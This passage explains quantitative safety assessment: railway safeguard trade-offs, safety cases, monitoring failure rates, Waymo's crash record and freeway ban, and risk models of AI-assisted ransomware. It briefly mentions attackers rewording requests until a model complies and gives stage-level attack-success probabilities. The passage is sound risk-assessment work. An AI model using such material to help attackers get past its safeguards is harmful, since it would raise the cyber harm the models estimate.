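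According to the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), most companies usually show that they have followed established good practice instead of doing this calculation for each safeguard. There is little established practice for ML components, so their developers will more often have to compare costs and benefits directly.

### One choice under three rules

All figures in this example are invented. A driverless line has 0.2 collisions a year with unreported obstacles, and each collision kills one person on average. The railway values preventing a death at £2 million, and a 1% loss of service costs it £100,000 a year. It is considering four safeguards.

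| Safeguard | Collisions removed | Running cost per year | Service lost | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the camera | 50% | £40,000 | 0% | £40,000 |
| Monitor that slows the train | 60% | £20,000 | 0.4% | £60,000 |
| Remote reviewer | 50% | £80,000 | 0.2% | £100,000 |
| Close the line in fog | 70% | £0 | 3% | £300,000 |

Suppose first that the safeguards work independently, so that their effects can be multiplied.

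In *plain cost-benefit analysis*, a safeguard is justified if it saves more than it costs. The monitor costs £60,000 and prevents 0.12 collisions a year, which saves £240,000. Retraining the camera then costs £40,000 and halves the remaining 0.08, which saves £80,000. The reviewer would cost £100,000 and halve the remaining 0.04, which would save only £40,000. Closing the line in fog would cost £300,000 and save £56,000. The railway therefore installs the monitor and retrains the camera.

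*ALARP* with D = 3 also requires the reviewer, who costs 2.5 times the value of the harm prevented. It does not require closing the line in fog, which would then prevent only £28,000 of harm at a cost of £300,000, a ratio of nearly 11. With D = 2, it would not require the reviewer either.

A *fixed target* does not depend on the value placed on the harm. If the limit is one collision in 75 years (0.013 a year), the ALARP set fails because it still allows one collision in 50 years. The cheapest set that meets the limit is retraining, the monitor and closing the line in fog.

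| Rule | Safeguards | Collisions per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Retraining, monitor | 0.04 | £100,000 |
| ALARP with D = 3 | Retraining, monitor, reviewer | 0.02 | £200,000 |
| Fixed target | Retraining, monitor, fog closure | 0.012 | £400,000 |

The last row overstates the risk reduction, because the monitor and the fog closure prevent many of the same collisions. Closing the line in fog removes 70% of collisions because 70% of them happen in fog. Suppose the monitor removes 75% of the collisions in fog and 25% of the others, which gives the same 60% overall. After retraining and the monitor, 0.0175 collisions a year remain in fog and 0.0225 in clear weather. Closing the line removes only the fog collisions, leaving one collision in 44 years, well short of the target. The railway then needs all four safeguards, which together cost £500,000 a year and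 reduce the rate to one collision in 89 years.

The reviewer's effect is the least certain figure. If the reviewer catches only 20% of misses, like the least experienced radiologists, all four safeguards together leave one collision in 56 years, so no combination meets the target. The railway would have to find a fifth safeguard or keep its drivers. Each year the reviewer would cost £100,000 and prevent harm worth only £16,000, so under ALARP the railway would no longer have to employ one.

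Uncertainty therefore affects the rules differently. For cost-benefit analysis and ALARP, the railway can use the average effect. If 20% and 50% are equally likely, the average is 35%, the benefit is £28,000, and the reviewer is not required at D = 3. For a fixed target that must hold with high confidence, the railway has to assume 20%. A trial with inserted pictures to reduce this uncertainty would cost far less than a year of the wrong choice.

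The value of one safeguard also depends on whether the others work. If retraining had no effect, the reviewer's benefit at a 50% catch rate would double to £80,000, and the case for employing one would be much stronger. The railway should therefore measure how well the retrained camera performs before deciding whether to employ a reviewer.

Whether a safeguard is justified can also depend on whose risk is counted. Closing the line in fog prevents 0.0175 deaths a year once the camera has been retrained and the monitor is in place. If the passengers drive instead and road crashes cause 0.01 deaths a year among them, more than half the benefit is lost. The UK government explains that ALARP covers only the risks and costs of the company's own business, so the railway would not have to count the road deaths. A cost-benefit analysis for society as a whole would include them.

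### Defending the choice in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim rests on narrower claims, each supported by evidence such as a test report. Britain required safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. Stroud (2026) recounts in a presentation for Adelard that these safety cases had to show that risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

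Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE divide the safety case for an ML component into two branches, one to show that the component meets a probabilistic target at a stated level of confidence and one to show that the remaining risk is ALARP. Both are needed because a component can satisfy one without satisfying the other. A sign recogniser may be as good as anyone can practicably make it and still miss one stop sign in 200, which is too many for a driverless car. A developer can also sometimes meet a target with little effort. For example, the target may be lenient for a machine that has never had a safety warning, because even a warning that often fails is an improvement. The developer must still improve the warning to satisfy the ALARP branch.

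Careful training and debugging support the ALARP branch, but they don't show how many faults remain, so Kläs and colleagues exclude them from the branch about the target. That branch relies on the specification, the tests and the safeguards in operation. In their stop-sign example, the limit of 0.2% corresponds to 200 misses in 100,000 test images, but the recogniser must miss fewer than 149 to reach the required confidence. If one label in 1,000 may be wrong, it must miss fewer than 64.

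Kläs and colleagues argue that a developer has to include labelling mistakes in the calculation because, in their experience, reducing such mistakes until they no longer matter would usually take far more effort than is reasonably practicable. In their view, the developer can't put these mistakes in the ALARP branch by arguing that the annotators did all they reasonably could.

For the driverless line, the main parts of the argument might look like this.

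| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| There is at most one collision in 75 years, with 95% confidence | Tests of the camera, monitor and reviewer together, with separate results for fog and clear weather | The test obstacles are easier to see than real ones |
| No train runs in fog | Tests of the visibility sensors and records of closures | Fog forms between two sensors |
| Further safeguards would cost grossly more than they are worth | A list of the rejected options with their costs and effects | A cheaper heat camera comes on the market |

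The railway can use the last column to see when to reopen the case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds conditions for the evidence, including that it be recent, representative and independent, and that field data be traceable to the system version they describe.

According to Adelard, the operator of a nuclear plant can justify an AI component by arguing that the plant tolerates the component's failures, that other parts of the system prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the component reduces larger risks than it creates. Different hazards may need different arguments. The operator also has to compare using the component with doing the job without AI. Adelard doubts that the risk from an AI system could be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) if the system had only marginal benefits on some inputs and introduced significant new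 ways to fail. The railway would likewise have to compare its four safeguards with keeping a driver in the cab.

A safety case can also leave out serious dangers. The British military had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the key dangers and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Anyone who writes a safety case to support a conclusion they already hold may make the same mistake, so someone else should try to refute the case.

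Length is another problem. The UK government complains that nuclear safety cases are too detailed and serve mainly to satisfy regulators. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announces a single guide for inspectors that replaces two earlier ones and should help operators return to documents they use in daily work. A dispatcher on the driverless line needs one page on when to close the line. The calculations behind that page still have to be available, because a regulator needs them to find mistakes such as counting the same foggy collisions twice.

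### Confidence in the whole argument

A safety case may contain a correctly calculated 95% bound and still be wrong because one of its assumptions is false. Some researchers have therefore tried to calculate confidence in the argument as a whole. Assessors rate their confidence in each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings. Some methods use Bayesian networks, and others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave part of the belief unassigned instead of dividing it all between "true" and "false".

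In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed twelve techniques. Proponents had usually supported their technique with an example that gave a plausible result, and seldom tested it by experiment or against the record of real systems. When Graydon and Holloway altered the examples, the techniques could give implausible results. They concluded that nobody should use these techniques to help decide whether to put a critical system into service without better evidence that they work.

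As a simple example, suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and an assessor calculates confidence in the argument by averaging the confidence in each claim. If nine claims are certain and the tenth is known to be false, the average is 90%, even though the argument has failed.

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby responded to this criticism by separating logic from probability. Assessors first check that the claims, if true, really establish the conclusion, and look for reasons why they might not. Only then do they add up the remaining doubts. If the argument needs all n claims and the doubt about claim i is dᵢ:

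confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

With ten claims and 1% doubt about each, confidence that all of them are true is at least 90%, even if the doubts are related. A claim known to be false has 100% doubt, which lowers the guaranteed confidence to zero, whereas an average could stay high. The guarantee still depends on how the 1% was estimated, and it doesn't cover assumptions that nobody wrote down.

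The 2025 study of confidence in frontier AI safety cases applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. Putting numbers on confidence in the argument was hard, but the attempt helped improve the argument. This supports using these numbers to find weak claims, but not yet to approve a system.

Even a reliable figure for confidence may be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a camera misses at most one obstacle in 1,000. If the argument is wrong, nothing in it limits how bad the camera could be, so the probability that it misses the next obstacle could be as high as:

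0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

Almost all of this total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so improving the camera to one miss in 10,000 would hardly change it. If separate evidence shows that the camera misses at most 5% of obstacles even when the argument is wrong, the total falls to 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, about a seventeenth as much. A lower speed limit also helps in that case, because the train's stopping distance does not depend on any claim about the camera.

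## Checking the estimate against operation

A safety case includes an estimate of how often a system will fail. Once a railway system is in service, the operator can check the estimate by counting failures per hour or per mile. Serious accidents are so rare that checking their rate this way could take decades. Engineers therefore also count milder events and decide in advance how many will trigger action.

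### Noticing that a rate has doubled

If events occur independently and at a constant rate, their number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k events is:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

Suppose a railway expects ten late detections a month, in which the camera reports an obstacle only after the train should have started braking. Some months will have 12 or 13 by chance, so the railway sets its alarm at 16. The monthly count has a 4.9% chance of reaching 16 if the true rate is ten, and an 84% chance if the rate has doubled to 20.

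| Events expected in the period | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |
| 20 | 29 | 3.4% | 97% |

An operator therefore needs to observe the system for long enough to expect about ten events at the old rate, which is about 100 years for a collision expected once in ten years.

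Repeated checks add false alarms. A railway that checks every month with an alarm threshold of 16 has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold to 19 reduces false alarms to about one every 12 years, but the chance of noticing a doubled rate in the first month falls to 62%. The chance of noticing it within two months is 85%. The railway could use both thresholds, examining the recordings at 16 and lowering the speed limit at 19 until it has found the cause.

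### Choosing leading indicators

A *leading indicator* is an event that happens more often than accidents and becomes more frequent when the risk of an accident rises. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that Waymo tracked the rates of low-severity events as leading indicators. Its 6.1 million miles with safety drivers were enough to detect moderate to large changes in those rates, but not in the rates of severe crashes.

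Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week without anyone at the wheel. The table applies the ten-event rule to the crash rates it publishes on its *Waymo Safety Impact* page.

| Event | Per million miles | Miles for ten events | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 15 million | 4 weeks |
| Crash in which any car's airbag opens | 0.29 | 34 million | 9 weeks |
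| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.011 | 900 million | over 4 years |

A frequent event is a poor indicator if it has different causes from the accidents that matter. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and in most collisions of this kind another driver hits the Waymo car from behind. Only 15 of about 183 injury crashes were collisions with other vehicles at intersections. If that number doubled, the total would rise by 8%, and an alarm on the total would probably miss it. Waymo could count intersection crashes separately, but it would have to drive about 180 million miles to expect ten of them.

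For the railway, a better indicator measures how well the camera does its own task, such as the distance at which it first reports an obstacle. The railway can also count how often the runtime monitor rejects an image. This count doesn't require labelled images, so it can reveal a change in the weather or a dirty lens within hours. A higher rejection rate is a good reason to check whether the camera is missing more obstacles, but it does not prove that it is.

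### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their number of crashes with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes.

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
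|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Any airbag opened | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 extends up to 8.8, which would still be 85% below the human figure. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, used the same method for the first 56.7 million miles. An earlier study at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the result has changed little as the fleet has grown.

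The human figures depend on several adjustments. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo built them from police records and official mileage estimates.

The benchmark leaves out freeways because Waymo's driverless service did not use them when the researchers built the benchmark. It also leaves out lorries and motorcycles.

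Crash rates differ between cities and between districts, so Waymo weights each district's human crash rate by the miles its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3 per million miles, but a fleet that does three quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 5.

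*Under-reporting.* Waymo has to report every injury crash, but human drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of theirs to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply this correction to the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

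A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to compare its rate with the 3.3 figure.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, handled under-reporting differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than theirs.

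The judgement is subjective, but it does not rely on an estimate of how many crashes people conceal. Some of the results for individual cities and crash types are based on very few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three. Waymo's own data now cover more miles and show large reductions for both.

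The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for under-reporting would raise the lower figure to 1.87. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Against a benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's reduction would be 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's weighting is the fairer comparison in principle, but the size of the reduction depends on it.

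Critics also point out that about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries, which answers most of the objection.

Critics also object that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues agree that the present benchmark shows how people actually drive, not how well they could, and warn that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a system safe. The record therefore supports a positive risk balance against average drivers, but not yet against careful ones.

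Quartz (2026) also reports the criticism that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. This limits the result to such roads but does not make it wrong there. The result also applies to only one company. In San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while its competitor Cruise crashed significantly more often. Other operators do not have to publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage but cannot show whether a company has more or fewer crashes in total.

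IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Waymo's own page is not designed for this either, because most of its results pool every software version since the service began. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles after four weeks, which would be easy to miss. The count for those four weeks would double from about 10 to 20.

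### What the record can show about deaths

In 2022, 42,514 people died on US roads over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 3.6 deaths in 271.3 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the yearly rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, which gives a range of 3.0 to 3.8 deaths over the same distance.

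The national figure includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. The data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. On city streets in the areas they studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about 6 vehicles in fatal crashes.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistical test. It counts three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless others are missing because police reports were unavailable. The table shows how often a fleet with the human rate would do as well by chance.

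| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance of this many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Zero or one fatal crash would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Two or three would not meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. A fleet with 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have only a 66% chance of having zero or one over this distance, and a fleet with half as many as human drivers would have a 20% chance. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of hundreds of millions of miles is therefore about right for a very safe car but too low for one that is moderately better than people.

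The reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. The injury reduction is weaker evidence about hazards that cause few injuries but are often fatal, such as driving into a stationary lorry at freeway speed.

### Freeways and recalls in November 2026

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

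Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its service on city streets continued. Later that month, Carscoops reported in "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day" that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

Waymo's crash statistics could not have predicted the freeway work-zone problem because they compare crashes on surface streets, and driving through a closed work zone without hitting anything does not count as a crash. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

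Such a hazard could go unnoticed in the average even after it began to injure people. Suppose a fleet enters work zones 50 times a year and hits a worker in 1 of every 100 entries. That adds 0.5 injury crashes a year. At Waymo's current rate and mileage, the fleet has about 140 injury crashes a year, so the total would rise by less than 0.4%, but road workers would bear nearly all of the added risk.

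An operator therefore needs a different threshold for events that, according to its safety case, should almost never happen. One entry into a closed work zone is enough to start an investigation, and a second with the same cause is a reason to stop driving in those conditions. The DMV's restriction followed this logic by removing freeways from the operating domain and leaving the rest of the service unchanged.

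Showing that a repair worked takes longer. The DMV noted that the entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. If a fleet used to enter a work zone once a month on average, the rule of three implies that its operator needs three months without an entry to be 95% confident that the repair reduced the rate. This assumes that the fleet passes as many work zones as before. While the cars are off the freeway, the evidence must come from simulation, closed tracks or drives with a safety driver.

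### A sepsis model in hospital

Failures that occur every day are much easier to check. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital.

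Of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, the model missed 1,709, or 67%. Its score was high enough for an alert in 6,971 of all 38,455 stays, but only about 12% of those 6,971 stays involved sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis may account for part of the gap, so distribution shift may not explain all of it.

A hospital could notice a shortfall of this size within days. Suppose it expected the model to miss 30% of cases and set an alarm to go off at 10 misses among the first 20 patients with sepsis. A model that performed as expected would trigger the alarm 5% of the time, while one that missed 67% of cases would trigger it 96% of the time. The Michigan hospital had about eight patients with sepsis a day, so it would have seen 20 in about three days.

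The count is reliable only if doctors diagnose sepsis independently of the model. If they look for it mainly in patients with an alert, they will overlook some of the cases the model missed, and the model will seem to miss fewer cases than it does. Successful treatment can make the model look worse than it is, because when an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, the hospital's records may count the alert as false. The hospital can reduce the first problem by having doctors review a random sample of patients without alerts. It could address the second by running the model silently for a few weeks before showing its alerts to anyone.

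## Applying the methods to general-purpose models

A hospital can count a sepsis model's failures because the model has one task. A *general-purpose model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot or a coding agent, can do thousands of tasks, and its developer has no similar count of the harms that matter most.

A general-purpose model has no fixed operating domain. Users decide what to ask, so nobody can specify an operational profile in advance, and the error probability per input has no single value. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) add in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that assessors cannot break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid.

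Some users also try to cause harm. Unlike fog in front of a railway camera, an attacker looks for the system's weak points and will keep rewording a request until the model answers it. This makes forecasts of rare outputs less reliable. The model can enable harm without making a mistake, for example by correctly writing the attack code a criminal asks for.

The most severe harms have no accident record. If three years pass without anyone using AI to start an epidemic, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one such attack a year, which is far too high to be useful.

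Developers have mostly measured what their models can do and added safeguards when a score passes a threshold. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its result. Similarly, a railway can't estimate the risk of a train hitting someone from its camera's miss rate alone, because the risk also depends on how often people cross the line.

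### A risk model for ransomware

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to supply the missing factors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They chose these by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic or in which AI would add little. For each one:

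yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In the most detailed example, groups of about ten criminals break into small and medium-sized companies through a flaw in a web application, steal and encrypt the companies' data, and demand a ransom. The first step is to estimate the harm without AI.

To count the attackers, Murray and colleagues start from about 700 "affiliates", crews that use ransomware supplied by someone else. They assume that 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of the 200 attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in through a software flaw. This gives 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9 groups, which they round to 10. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year.

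They then split an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. Each probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the previous stage. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Stage | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
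| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Control the malware remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt files and disable backups | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay roughly $550,000. The yearly harm is therefore:

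10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

These figures imply that each group succeeds about 13 times a year. The police and industry records that Murray and colleagues cite suggest three to six victims a year per affiliate. Many affiliates are only one or two people, so both figures could be right. But if each group had only six victims a year, the estimate would fall by more than half.

### Linking benchmark scores to the stages

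The next step is to estimate *uplift*, the amount by which AI increases each factor. No data connect a benchmark score to the success rate of real attacks, so SaferAI uses expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements.

A pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that records the fastest human team's time on each. For several exercises, cybersecurity experts imagined a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. They estimated a criminal group's chance of creating working malware with that model's help, given a 25% chance without AI. They then discussed their estimates in two groups and revised them.

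| Fastest human team's time on the exercise | Group A, revised | Group B, revised |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that the exercises are isolated puzzles, but real malware must overcome many connected obstacles at once. In the last row, Group A's average would multiply the harm from the whole attack by 2.3, and Group B's by 1.3.

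The agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks. One member of Group A changed their answer in the last row from 40% to 55% after the discussion. The last two rows also come from only five people.

For the ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value. The benchmarks are also poor proxies for some factors. For example, the model uses Cybench as a proxy for skill at negotiating a ransom, partly because some Cybench exercises involve cryptography.

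Nine experts could not make these estimates for all nine attacks, so the other eight risk models rely on simulated experts, which are five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a different professional background in its instructions. On ransomware, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Five copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

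### From ranges to a distribution of yearly harm

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' ranges:

1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's ranges.
3. Multiply the values to get a yearly harm.
4. Repeat many times and sort the results.

Taking every factor from the same expert keeps one person's high estimates together. If the simulation mixed experts, high and low estimates would partly cancel out and the final range would be too narrow.

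With 100,000 draws from the simulated experts, the ransomware model gives these results.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves both benchmarks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The range in the first row spans a factor of 200. It describes uncertainty about the *average* yearly harm, so $1.7 billion is not the damage to expect in one bad year out of twenty.

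It would also be a mistake to compare the $103 million with the earlier $102 million and conclude that AI made no difference. The earlier figure is a product of most likely values, while Murray and colleagues measure uplift by comparing means, and a long upper tail pulls a mean upwards. For quantities, they use a distribution with:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of attackers is between 1 and 40 and most likely 10, the mean is 13.5. Suppose an expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 11 but gives a range of only 5 to 17. The mean then falls to 11, so the model shows fewer attackers even though the expert expected more.

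In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm, but it apparently reduced the expected harm from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these apparent reductions partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. The simulated experts' answers also raised the possibility that AI tools slow skilled attackers down.

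The models leave out defenders' use of AI and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. To account for safeguards, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past them. This factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds. If attacks cause $100 million of harm without AI and $150 million with it, safeguards that stop three quarters of attackers from using the AI leave a total of 100 + 0.25 × 50 = $112.5 million. Multiplying the whole $150 million by 0.25 would give $37.5 million, which wrongly assumes that the safeguards also prevent attacks that criminals can carry out without AI.

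### A longer list with coarser scores

SaferAI models a few scenarios in detail, while Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment try to cover as many hazards as possible and score them more roughly. Their assessors start from a list of the system's *aspects*, which include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). For a coding agent, the list might include the ability to find software flaws, knowledge of how power stations are controlled, and internet access.

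The assessors then trace pathways between these aspects and harm, working in both directions. They might work forward from the agent's ability to find flaws and arrive at a blackout. Working back from the blackout, they might notice that the agent could also cause one by accident while repairing a utility's software, a pathway that a risk model built only around attackers would omit.

Each pathway gets a band for severity and a band for likelihood instead of an exact figure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the result as a ten-level risk matrix, with severity running from marginal to globally catastrophic. The likelihood comes from:

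P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Invented figures of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.1 give a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁴. If the last two figures could each be three times higher or lower, the probability could be anywhere from 10⁻⁴ to 8 × 10⁻³, which covers nearly two tenfold bands. Assessors therefore need to record this range next to the band. Wisakanto and colleagues ask them to document their evidence and assumptions, and a software workbook combines the scores into a report card.

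The longer list reduces the chance of missing a hazard, although Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios can be overwhelming. The list is less useful for choosing a safeguard, because a single probability of harm given misuse does not show which stage to block. In the ransomware model, an assessor can see that running malicious code is the least certain stage, and that better detection there would reduce the contribution of every later stage. A developer could use the long list to find the worst pathways and then model those stage by stage.

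### Replacing a guess with an experiment

Some of the guesses can be tested. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

In a model of biological attacks, this result can replace the experts' estimate of how much AI helps a novice with laboratory work. The simulation should use a range that includes no effect and a moderate increase but leaves out a very large one, because the trial could have missed a moderate increase. Suppose that 10% of novices would finish the tasks without AI and that the two groups were about equal in size. The trial would almost certainly have detected an increase to 50%, but it would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting an increase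 to 20%.

The trial covers one stage and one kind of attacker. It does not measure how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain the materials, or how much AI helps a trained biologist.

Its result also applies only to the models it tested, and developers have since released much more capable ones. When an engineer updates a railway camera, evidence from the old version still counts if the new one is probably no worse. With misuse, a more capable model is likely to be more dangerous, so a reassuring result for an old model is weak evidence that its successor is safe. Murray and colleagues make a related point in defence of expert elicitation, arguing that experiments can measure only systems that exist and that nobody can run a realistic trial of state spies attacking their targets.

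Researchers could combine the two methods by running the models from the trial on a biology benchmark and requiring the experts' curve to match the trial's result at the models' score. The experts would then have to estimate only how uplift grows beyond that point. Repeating the trial with newer models would supply a second fixed point and show how fast uplift grows.

### An outside review of a developer's estimate

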